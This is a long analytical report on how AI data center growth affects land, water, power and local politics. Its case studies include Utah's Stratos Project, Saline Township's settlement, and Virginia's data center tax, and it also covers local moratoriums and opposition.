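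Data center developers can also outbid home builders for land, because land is a small part of what a data center costs. In a hypothetical case, a $1 billion data center needs 50 acres, and competition raises the price from $100,000 to $1 million an acre. The data center becomes about 4.5 percent more expensive, while a builder who puts eight homes on each acre would have to add more than $110,000 to the price of every home. Zoning often keeps the two uses apart, so this competition matters most where both are allowed and land is scarce. There is stronger evidence that data centers compete with housing for electricity, as in west London, where builders had land but could not get a connection.

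### Noise and air pollution

Air cooling saves water but can make a site louder, because it relies on large fans that may run day and night. Sites that generate their own power add the noise of turbines or engines. Air pollution depends mostly on the power supply. LSE cites an estimate that xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which uses gas turbines, emits 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, making it one of the largest sources in the area. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog.

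Overheating would quickly cost an operator money. The noise and exhaust do not interfere with the computers, so the operator has little commercial reason to reduce them unless neighbors complain or regulators set limits.

### The Stratos Project

The Stratos Project raises most of these issues at an unusual scale. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the TV show *Shark Tank*, wants to build a data center with its own power plant in Hansel Valley, Box Elder County, Utah. The valley is near the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. He chose the valley because a gas pipeline runs through it, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

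The original plan covered about 40,000 acres, or 62 square miles, an area larger than Bryce Canyon National Park. Its projected capacity was up to 9 gigawatts, and FOX 13 News pointed out that New York City uses about 10. One of the land's three parts was for the data center and power plant, and the Daily Herald reports that the other two might hold factories, shops and hotels. Most of the area would stay undeveloped, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, and the developer would lease land back to ranchers for grazing. Much of the land is difficult to farm.

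The Stratos project went through the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that can take over planning powers in an area if the local government consents. *MIDA Loan Approval Committee Meeting* (2026), the minutes for April 24, records five unanimous votes on the project in about an hour. The board adopted the project plan and development standards, including conditions on noise and light. It also set the data center's energy tax at 0.5 percent, although it could have charged 6 percent. O'Leary told the board that Utah's ability to move quickly had made the project possible. County commissioners consented on May 4, and they expect at least $30 million a year in revenue from the first phase and about $108 million once everything is built.

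These votes set the rules for the site but did not permit construction. The developer still needed water rights and permits for air pollution and wastewater. It withdrew its first water application on May 6, after thousands of Utahns had protested, and later withdrew a second. Deseret News (2026) reports that 53 percent of 802 Utah voters polled in May opposed the project.

On June 1, Stuart Adams, who leads the state senate and chairs MIDA, asked O'Leary to cut the project area to about 10,000 acres. The Utah Senate's *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (2026) describes the request as a response to public feedback. Three days later, O'Leary agreed to remove 20,050 of the approved zone's 41,200 acres. Adams acknowledged that his request had no legal force, so O'Leary probably agreed mostly because of public pressure.

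But the data center was always going to occupy only a fraction of the zone. Removing half the acreage protects that land from later development but may not reduce the gas, water or electricity the project would use. The limits on power apply only to the first phase. Deseret News reports that O'Leary had already agreed, at the governor's request, to limit his applications to 1 gigawatt for that phase. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reports in *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* that by October the company was describing a first phase of up to 1.5 gigawatts of generation and a long-term total of up to 9.

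In May the governor's office told residents that the site would use closed-loop chilling with dry cooling and that there would be "no continuous water draw". It compared the campus's continuing needs to those of a large office complex. The developer's third water application, filed on October 15, describes 11 clusters of data centers and 7.5 gigawatts of power generation, which together would consume 987 acre-feet of water a year, or about 880,000 gallons a day. The office's description may have been fair for the computers' cooling alone, but people asking how much water the project would use needed a figure that included the power plant.

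For a project of this size, 987 acre-feet is very little. KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* quotes Paul Palandjian, chief executive of O'Leary's company, who compares it to the water use of a golf course in southern Utah and says it is about a tenth of what a coal plant would use. The ecologist Ben Abbott thinks it is too little to be credible. In KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*, he says that with gas engines the plant would have to use 10 to 100 times less water per unit of power than the best facilities today, and that no combined-cycle gas plant has achieved such a ratio.

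Abbott may be overstating the second point, because some gas plants in dry regions are air-cooled and consume very little water. The stronger complaint is that the developer hasn't explained how it would reach its figure. One part of the application describes combined-cycle plants, which use steam as well as gas turbines, and another describes piston engines. Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*, adds that the company is also considering renewables. Until the company chooses how to generate its power, the main input to the model that produced the 987 acre-feet figure could change.

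The water now irrigates Bar H Ranch, which may divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year from a spring-fed stream. The developer argues that little of this water leaves the ranch today. It proposes to send what the project does not consume through a 2.5-mile pipeline toward the lake, so that more water reaches the lake than does now. That could happen if the ranch consumes more water than the data center project would.

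The comparison depends on how much water the ranch has consumed, which could be well below the legal maximum, and on how much of its irrigation water already seeps toward the lake underground. The state's wildlife agency objects that the application appears to enlarge the water right, which could harm wildlife and the agency's water supply during a severe drought. Earthjustice, a law firm representing five environmental groups, adds that the change would turn a seasonal farm supply into a year-round industrial one. The change in timing matters because a farmer can leave a field unplanted in a dry year, whereas a data center's owner would lose a lot of money by shutting it down. The developer acknowledges it doesn't know how much of the pipeline's water would reach the lake.

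Using less water does not reduce the heat the site has to release. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that the original plan would release nearly 16 gigawatts of heat into the valley. Gas plants turn about 57 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so 9 gigawatts of electricity requires nearly 16 gigawatts of fuel. The power plant releases the rest of that energy as heat, and the computers turn the electricity into heat too. Grist notes that electricity normally becomes heat in homes and businesses spread over a wide area.

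Davies expects a heat island that could devastate the local ecology. Simple physics puts the total heat released at about 13 gigawatts for the current 7.5-gigawatt plan. The damage is less certain because it depends on how wind and the shape of the valley disperse the heat. *Estimated Emissions and Water Consumption from the Proposed Stratos Data Center*, by the advocacy group Utah Clean Energy, estimates that a 9-gigawatt combined-cycle plant would burn about 448 billion cubic feet of gas a year, roughly 1.5 times as much as all of Utah uses.

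No construction has begun. By October the developer had secured about 11,000 acres through purchase agreements and raised $20 million, though the project's power plant alone would cost billions. Three lawsuits were pending, and opponents had failed to put the county's decisions on the November ballot.

More than 900 formal protests against the water application had arrived by the December 1 deadline, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). The objectors include a canal company with older rights in the same basin. The state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, will probably hold a hearing and may take up to 18 months to decide, after which either side can go to court. She must consider whether water is available, whether the project is financially feasible, and whether it would harm other rights holders or the public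 welfare.

The two approval processes give opposite evidence about premise 3. A body designed to attract development set the project's planning rules in about an hour, before most residents had heard of the project. But the project also needs water, and Utah's water law lets anyone object for $15 and allows the state engineer to refuse applications. That older, slower process has so far led the developer to withdraw two applications, ask for less water and promise to publish its meter readings.

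## How laws, taxes and planning decisions are changed to suit data centers

The Utah authority that set the Stratos Project's planning rules existed before the developer arrived. Rules and agencies can be part of a constructed environment, much as a beaver dam is. People set them up for one purpose, but they stay in place and affect what others can build later.

In 1974, Michigan's legislature passed a law that lets towns cut property taxes on industrial sites. Such tax breaks were for manufacturers that employed many people, according to *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026). Half a century later, Van Buren Township used the same law to give Google a 12-year tax break on a $7.8 billion data center project, the Belleville Area Independent reports.

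Unlike a dam, a law doesn't decay on its own, so λ₁ in the resource model from biology would stay at 1 until legislators repealed the law or it expired. Such lasting rules support premise 1, but they support premise 4 only if they lead companies to build data centers they would not otherwise have built.

### From site search to permit

A developer usually looks for power first, then for land near it, and takes out options to buy that land. The table shows the decisions that typically follow in the United States. Their order varies, and developers often work on several at once.

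| Step | Who decides | What residents can do | What they may not know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site search | Developer, landowners, utility | Nothing | That there is a project |
| Confidentiality agreement | Developer and local officials | Request public records | Which company is involved |
| Rezoning | Planning commission, then elected board | Speak at hearings; in some states, petition for a referendum | Who will use the site, and its final cost |
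| Utility contract | State regulator | Send comments; question the utility if there is a full hearing | Prices and exit terms |
| Tax agreement | Elected board, sometimes a state agency | Speak at a hearing | How much the tax break will cost if the project grows |
| Environmental permits | State and federal agencies | Comment on wetlands, wells and generators | Less, but the main decisions are over |

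Companies often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before discussing a project. They have ordinary commercial reasons, such as preventing landowners from raising their prices when they learn that a technology company is buying. But officials may then know about a project for months before residents do, and can't discuss it with them.

Secrecy can continue after a site opens. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers there used. The city dropped the case about a year later, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

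Residents have the most influence at the rezoning step, because an elected board can refuse the request. In Saline Township, Michigan, a data center project went ahead even though the board had refused to rezone the land.

### Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people south of Ann Arbor. In the summer of 2025, the developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland so it could build a data center on 250 of them. In The Sun Times News' *An inside glimpse at a no win decision for Saline Township leaders*, the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, says the proposal "just suddenly came to the township", with no earlier discussions. The planning commission rejected the request after a public hearing, and on September 10 the elected board also rejected it, four to one. The treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and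 local emergency services weren't ready for it.

Two days later, Related Digital and the landowners sued. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. The township was vulnerable because it had no industrial land. Lucas told residents that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages. He said a court had recently ordered another Michigan township to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, although he called such outcomes rare (Planet Detroit, 2025). Saline's insurance for zoning cases covered only $500,000, including legal fees. The board also worried that the developer might bring in a public university as a partner. Local zoning doesn't apply to public universities, so the township could have ended up with a data center that it could neither regulate nor tax.

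On October 1 the board voted, again four to one, to negotiate a settlement. A judge signed it on October 15, so no court decided whether the township had broken the law. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". The developer agreed to pay $14 million for farmland preservation, community projects and fire services, according to Planet Detroit (2025). It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels and a ban on expanding the site. Sheldon, in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*, lists further terms, including a ban on water-intensive evaporative cooling and a fund of at least $5 million for eventually dismantling the facility.

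The companies did not publicly announce until October 30 that Oracle would operate the data center for OpenAI. The utility, DTE Electric, then asked the state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, to approve two contracts with an Oracle subsidiary for 1,383 MW. The commission heard from thousands of worried residents but approved the contracts on December 18 without a contested case, a hearing in which opponents can examine the evidence and question the utility. The commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) explains that the law allows approval without such a hearing when a contract won't raise other customers' costs. The commission made DTE responsible for any costs it can't recover from the Oracle subsidiary, and required DTE to cut power to the data center before other customers in an emergency.

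These conditions may well protect households. But the regulator also cited a net benefit to other customers of about $300 million, a figure that DTE calculated itself and that no opposing party had a chance to test. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, is asking an appeals court to order a full hearing. The contracts were still heavily redacted in August 2026, according to her office's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026).

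Residents also tried to reverse the township's decision. In January 2026 the board formally rezoned the land as industrial, which residents could challenge in a referendum. The board then changed the zoning back to agricultural. The township's outside lawyer, David Landry, said this would keep other industries off the land if the data center ever closed. The change also ended the referendum campaign, because the site was now governed by the settlement, which voters can't overturn, as Sheldon reports in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path*. In Augusta Township, in the same county, the decision was an ordinary rezoning, which voters rejected in August 2026. By December another data center developer was exploring a project there, according to Allnutt (2026) in *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project*.

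One Saline resident, Kathryn Haushalter, asked the court to let her challenge the settlement. The judge refused, partly because she had applied months after the case closed. A lawyer for the developer and landowners told the court that the developers had already paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit, and that $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order (Planet Detroit). Less than four months had passed since the settlement, so this was unusually fast lock-in.

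The settlement also obliged the township to halve the project's property taxes for 12 years. The developer valued the project at $4.8 billion at the time of the settlement and at $43 billion by July 2026. At the higher value, the full tax would be about $294 million a year, so the break had grown to $147 million. On July 14 the board tried to limit the break to the original $4.8 billion valuation, which would have made it worth less than $20 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break*. Three days later, the trustees unanimously granted the full break. WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026) reports that Landry had advised them that the settlement required it. In August, Haushalter and an attorney asked the State Tax Commission to reject the break because the township had never held a legally required public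 hearing. Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026) traces the omission to the September 2025 meeting, where Lucas said the hearing was unnecessary because the board had just rejected the project.

The timing of this case fits premise 3. The township took about two months to refuse the project and five weeks to accept it, and residents have spent more than a year trying to undo that acceptance. However, the rule that decided the case wasn't adapted for AI, since a quarry or an apartment developer could have sued on the same grounds.

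Lucas expects the township to be safer from such lawsuits now that it has an industrial site, so the first data center may make a second one harder to build there. But developers elsewhere have seen that suing a small township without industrial land can work.

### Virginia's exemption and its new tax

Since 2010 Virginia has exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption costs the state more as the industry grows, and operators benefit again each time they replace their servers. AI has probably increased the cost further, because a data center full of AI chips holds far more valuable equipment than an ordinary one of the same size. Shimel (2026) reports in *The AI Mirror* that the state gave up $1.941 billion in tax revenue in fiscal 2025, but notes that this figure comes from company reports that nobody independently validated.

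The exemption nearly prevented Virginia from passing a budget in 2026. Democrats in the state Senate wanted to end it in 2027, eight years early. Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, wanted to keep it until the state's existing agreements with companies ran out, as News From The States reports. In mid-June the Senate proposed keeping the exemption and charging data centers a fee on their diesel generators. According to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026), the fee would have raised $582 million in fiscal 2027.

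On June 22 Virginia legislators agreed to tax data centers' electricity, the first such tax in any US state. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. The state keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. The budget became law at the end of June with the sales-tax exemption for data centers intact, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

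A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million in tax before any refund. The tax reaches the state's $600 million limit when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, the industry as a whole pays no more tax for using more electricity, so the tax does little to discourage growth. Even at the limit, it recovers only about 31 percent of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

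The exemption lasts 25 years, while the tax expires after two unless legislators renew it. Companies planning a data center need to know their costs well in advance, so a state has a good reason to keep its promises to them. As a result, changes that favor the industry tend to last longer than changes against it.

Still, Virginia put a new tax on an industry that it had spent years attracting. Technology companies had defended their incentives by threatening to move elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that legislators thought they could impose the tax because this threat became weaker once other states began considering restrictions and moratoriums. Growth in data centers had produced opposition in many places at once, which gave Virginia, the state with the most data centers, more bargaining power.

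### Fast tracks in Washington and London

In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease sites for AI data centers. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with a broader one. The new order requires agencies to find suitable federal land and to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large projects, generally those that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

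An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law or rezone a township, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. But local zoning generally doesn't apply on federal land, so a project there could avoid the step where Saline's residents had the most influence. Schneier and Sanders write in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that the administration has signaled its willingness to override state objections. In December 2025, Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws, partly through lawsuits and partly through a proposal to Congress, though he told the officials drafting the proposal to leave most state rules on data center infrastructure alone.

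Britain announced "AI growth zones" in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire. The government offers data centers in these zones help with planning and grid connections, and plans cheaper electricity for those in areas with surplus power. Developers in a zone still need planning permission. The local council normally decides whether to grant it, but since early 2026 developers of large data centers have been able to ask for a government minister to decide instead, under the system for nationally significant projects. Residents can still object under that system, but the minister, unlike local councillors, doesn't depend on their votes in a local election.

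### What host communities gain

Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reports that the companies behind the project promise 2,500 construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 jobs across the county. The tax break is about $327,000 a year for each permanent job on the site. If the 1,500 county jobs are on top of those 450 and all of them are created, it is still about $75,000 a year per job.

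Even after the tax break, the data center would still pay far more than farmland does, an average of $147 million a year at its current valuation. About $105 million of this would go to state and local education and $27 million to the county. Lucas points out that the owners had withdrawn the land from a state farmland preservation program, so houses might well have replaced the farm if the data center had not.

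Oracle said in its application that work on the site began on February 6, 2026, five months before the board granted the tax break. The company may have been counting on the break because of the settlement. But the developer had sued to get the site, and the project then grew ninefold in value, so the developer probably didn't need a subsidy that grew with the project.

Northern Virginia has gained the most from data centers. Loudoun County had 209 completed data centers at the start of 2026, according to Shimel, and it has used the revenue to lower its property tax rate. The 2024 study for Virginia's legislature found that data centers provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in places with established clusters. It estimated that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs statewide, counting suppliers and the businesses where workers spend their wages. Most of these jobs depend on continued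 construction, and a typical large building employs only about 50 people once it is running.

The state gives up sales tax on data centers, while counties collect property tax from them. A county board can therefore approve a data center that is excellent for its own budget but loses money for the state, and households across the region may pay more for electricity.

### Why officials agree

Competition for investment best explains the state tax breaks. Virginia's legislative researchers estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment that received the state's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer credited an earlier law lowering the cost of AI infrastructure as a key factor in winning the Saline project, according to The Saline Post's *Gov. Whitmer Announces Open AI, Oracle Behind Saline Township Data Center*. Governors have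 a reason to credit laws they signed, so the Virginia estimate is better evidence. If it is roughly right, the exemption made later data centers in Virginia more likely, as premise 4 requires. But much of that investment would have gone to other states, so the estimate doesn't show that the exemption increased the total number of data centers.

There is less evidence that lobbying and campaign money influence these decisions. Schneier and Sanders report that political committees linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions of dollars in a 2026 congressional primary in New York. But the two sides were fighting over AI safety regulation, and such spending does little to explain why a county approves a data center. In Saline, some residents accused board members of taking bribes. The officials deny this, and it is unlikely because the board originally voted against the project. Money mattered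 there mainly because the developer could afford a long lawsuit and the township couldn't.

National security is mostly a federal concern, and it helps explain the interest in federal land. Companies also appeal to it. When the Saline contracts won approval, an Oracle executive wrote that "America is closer to winning the AI race" (Pitcock (2025), in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*). Such appeals make it harder for a state to refuse a project, but neither Saline's trustees nor Virginia's senators seem to have based their decisions on national security.

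Local benefit is the simplest explanation where officials wanted the project, as in Van Buren Township, which Google agreed to give $15.4 million for public works. It doesn't explain what happened in Saline, where the board rejected the project when it was free to choose.

### Railways and factories

Governments have changed their laws at least this much for earlier industries. Between 1850 and 1871, Congress granted railway companies more than 100 million acres of public land. States let the companies take private land along their routes if they compensated the owners, and towns went into debt to attract a line. By comparison, a 12-year tax break and a quick zoning settlement are modest. Most of the legal tools are also old, including the 1974 Michigan law.

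Data centers differ from factories most clearly in what governments get in return for tax breaks. A town that gave a factory a tax break usually expected hundreds or thousands of jobs, and the factory then depended on local workers, as Alcan's smelter did. A $43 billion data center with 450 employees depends much less on local people. It offers tax revenue instead, but officials often agree to give up part of that.

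Relying on this revenue could also make county boards listen less to their residents. A county that gets nearly a third of its income from data centers looks a little like a rentier state, with data centers in place of oil. The comparison has limits, since residents can still vote the board out, and nobody appears to have tested whether boards in such counties do listen less.

Railway history also shows that people can take back some of what their governments gave away. In the 1870s, farmers in the Midwest persuaded several state legislatures to limit what railways could charge, and Congress began regulating interstate railways in 1887, 16 years after the last land grants. Virginia also took 16 years to go from its exemption to its electricity tax. But the farmers had an advantage that a data center's neighbors usually lack, because besides voting, they grew the grain that the railways were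 paid to carry.

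## Local opposition and how much control it gives people

People who live near a data center may have little they can withhold from it, but they can vote, sign petitions and fill public hearings. They did so across the United States in 2026, stopping some projects and delaying many more, though construction still reached a record that year.

### What counts as control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a community must therefore be able to choose a goal, notice when events depart from it, and change the outcome. For example, a town that wants to keep its farmland needs to hear about a proposed data center before the important decisions are made. It also needs a legal power that still works if the developer objects.

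That power must be strong enough to overcome whatever gets in the way, a condition that Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. The bodies that act for the same people also need roughly compatible goals. Finally, the outcome must be uncertain beforehand. A town that bans data centers where no developer wanted to build hasn't yet shown that it has any control over them.

Under this definition, people have control if they can get the things they care about, so they can lose it without AI gaining it. The definition therefore suits an argument in which nobody takes over.

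A town can control whether a data center is built there without affecting how much the country builds. Suppose a developer applies to ten towns, each with a 75 percent chance of refusing. If the towns decide independently, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one accepts, so the data center will very likely open even if most of the towns refuse it. A statewide pause is different because a single decision applies to every town in the state.

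### Polls and ballots

Most Americans don't want a data center near them. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction and 14 percent were comfortable with a data center nearby (Shah, 2026, *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*). The mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, cites a Gallup poll in which over 70 percent opposed data centers in their area (Jeffrey, 2026, *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*). TechRadar reports a lower figure, 59 percent (*59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*).

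Shah and Jeffrey give only the results, without the exact questions or sample sizes, so the gap between 59 and 70 percent could easily come from the wording. The questions also measure different things, since someone who isn't comfortable with a data center nearby may not oppose it. Someone who does oppose it may be happy for another town to have it, so support for a general pause is more relevant to the total amount built. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of respondents in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new construction.

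Votes are stronger evidence than polls because many of them have legal force. On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five full bans, twelve partial bans, and, in Maine, three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four rezonings that would have let developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. However, nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

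*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens started more than half of these ballot measures. This shows residents could set a goal without waiting for officials. It also makes the places that voted unrepresentative, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. Just over half of the contests were in Ohio.

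Grove City, Ohio, went further than a single refusal. Its voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. This comes closer to control as Chin and colleagues define it, because residents can judge each project separately and change their minds later.

Opponents have also tried to recall local officials who approve data centers, which means voting them out before their terms end. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) describes a wave of these campaigns. A successful recall doesn't cancel a permit or contract the official has already approved, so its main effect is probably to make other officials more cautious.

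### The spread of moratoriums

More than 300 cities, towns and counties had banned or paused hyperscale data centers by July 2026, according to a count by The Information that Shah cites. Jeffrey's October figure of nearly 500 includes places still considering a moratorium, so the two counts can't be used to measure how fast moratoriums spread. Aton (2026) explains in *Coming to a county near you* that most local moratoriums are pauses while officials write standards, and that companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few statehouses.

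Lochbuie's moratorium lasts five years, compared with six months or a year in many other places. Jeffrey proposed it because of worries about water, and says the public meeting drew more people than any the mayor had seen. A developer can wait out a six-month pause, but five years is long enough for it to give up on the town.

New York was the first state to act, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14 to create a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. Earlier in the year, Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoriums. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for pauses. An executive order is easier to undo than a law, so New York's pause depends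 heavily on who is governor.

The most surprising pause came in Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's densest cluster of data centers. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that the county's supervisors voted in November to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months. If reliance on data center revenue made county boards stop listening to residents, one would expect to see it in Loudoun. But the county's existing data centers will keep paying taxes during the pause, so a year without new approvals costs it little at first.

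*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Early restrictions avoid the problem of people noticing a project too late, which confidentiality agreements make worse. But a count of moratoriums overstates how much building they prevent, because some cover places where no developer has applied.

### When a refusal doesn't hold

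Hill County appears to have been the first county in Texas to pass a data center moratorium. A developer sued it for $100 million in damages, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026). In June 2026 the county rescinded the moratorium and adopted a checklist of requirements for developers instead (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). About four months later, Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

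Both counties noticed the issue in time and considered a clear response, but Hill County couldn't sustain it and Forsyth County didn't try. Saline Township had the same problem when a developer sued it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these governments lacked requisite variety, since their options were too weak for the obstacle they faced.

Petitions can fail for procedural reasons. In Independence, Missouri, opponents wanted a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled that the ordinance was not subject to one, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

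A moratorium can also exempt parts of a county. The one in Washington County, Maryland, does not apply in the county's nine municipalities, including Hagerstown. A developer could get around such a moratorium by moving a few miles. *Washington County Just Admitted Its Data Center Moratorium Is Bullshit* (Hagerstown Rapid Response, 2026) complains about this exemption. The newsletter is openly hostile to the county, but the exemption is confirmed in the county's own statement.

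More than 8,000 people joined a Facebook group against Project Sail, a proposed data center of 4.9 million square feet in Coweta County, Georgia. The county's elected board still approved it by three votes to two, citing long-term financial benefits. Most of the county's 160,000 residents may have agreed with the board. If so, the county as a whole controlled the decision, even though the people living beside the site did not.

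Officials sometimes turn against a project after approving it. Leaders in Imperial County, California, came to oppose a million-square-foot data center that the county had already approved, according to *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center* (Brennan, 2026). Challenging an approved project is usually harder than refusing one.

### How many projects opposition stops

Two organizations publish the most widely cited counts, and they measure different things. Data Center Watch, run by 10a Labs, includes projects that opponents only delayed. It sells its detailed reports on political risk, so it has some interest in the risk looking large. Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition stopped. Its figures here come from Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, and McLaren (2026), in *Data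 center cancellations double*. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | What counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Relae, in Johnson | Stopped | 7 | – |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
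| July–September 2026 | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The number falls from 45 projects to 16 because Relae leaves out delays, not because opposition declined. The fall from 75 to 45 is harder to dismiss. Opposition may have eased after a record first quarter, but developers may also have begun to avoid places where they expected to lose. *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) also reports a record number of cancellations in the first quarter, based on a separate count.

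It is often unclear whether local opposition was the main reason a project stopped. Of the 16 projects Relae lists, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, so the cause is fairly clear in those cases. The developers of the other five withdrew. A developer that can't find a customer or a grid connection may withdraw while residents are protesting, and a tracker could easily attribute the withdrawal to the protests.

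Opponents have so far stopped a small share of what developers plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $64 billion that opponents stopped in one quarter is about 2 percent of that. If they stopped as much every quarter for five years, and the projects didn't move elsewhere, they would block nearly $1.3 trillion, or over 40 percent.

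Relae's 16 projects were worth an average of $4 billion each, compared with just under $1 billion for projects on the industry list. Opponents may be concentrating on the largest sites, but trackers are also more likely to notice those sites. All these values come from plans, and developers can announce more than they would have built.

Counts of completed data centers are older and less exact. Shah cites a Bloomberg News analysis that found companies opened more than 160 AI data centers in the United States in three years, 70 percent more than in the previous three. That is about 13 a quarter, close to the 16 projects that opponents stopped in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures are hard to compare, because many of those 16 would not have opened for years and Relae's count is not limited to data centers built for AI.

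Data center capacity has continued to grow. In the first half of 2026, it reached 10.9 gigawatts in the main markets tracked by the real estate company CBRE, with only 1.4 percent vacant, and construction set a record (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). Demand, construction and investment are still accelerating despite local opposition and shortages of power and workers, according to Vincent (2026, *Reports*).

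Growth might have been faster without the opposition. Up to half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 could arrive late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). But shortages of turbines, transformers and grid connections also cause delays, so this figure can't measure the opposition's effect.

### Whether refused projects disappear or move

Because there is so little vacant capacity, a company that loses one site has a strong reason to look for another. Many refused projects therefore probably move elsewhere, but the evidence is limited to a few local cases.

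After Lochbuie passed its moratorium, neighboring Brighton announced a proposal for a data center. It isn't clear that the moratorium led to the proposal, since the developer may never have considered Lochbuie. Brighton residents then opposed the data center too. The developer withdrew, and the city council advanced its own one-year moratorium.

In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a developer abandoned a plan for a data center, and the landowner now plans to use the site for homes, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). The industry has probably lost that site, but the company that would have used the data center may have rented space elsewhere.

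Data center construction has also shifted between regions. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in the amount under construction, according to Vincent's article on CBRE. Opposition in Virginia could have contributed, but so could the long waits for electricity there. It also isn't clear that developers would face less opposition around Atlanta, since nearby DeKalb County has restricted hyperscale data centers.

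None of these cases traces a rejected project to a new site. To do that, researchers would have to track the developer, its customer and its request for power separately, because a developer might give up entirely while its customer leases the same amount of computing from a competitor in another state. A count of cancelled projects would record that as a victory for opponents, even though the total amount of computing hadn't changed.

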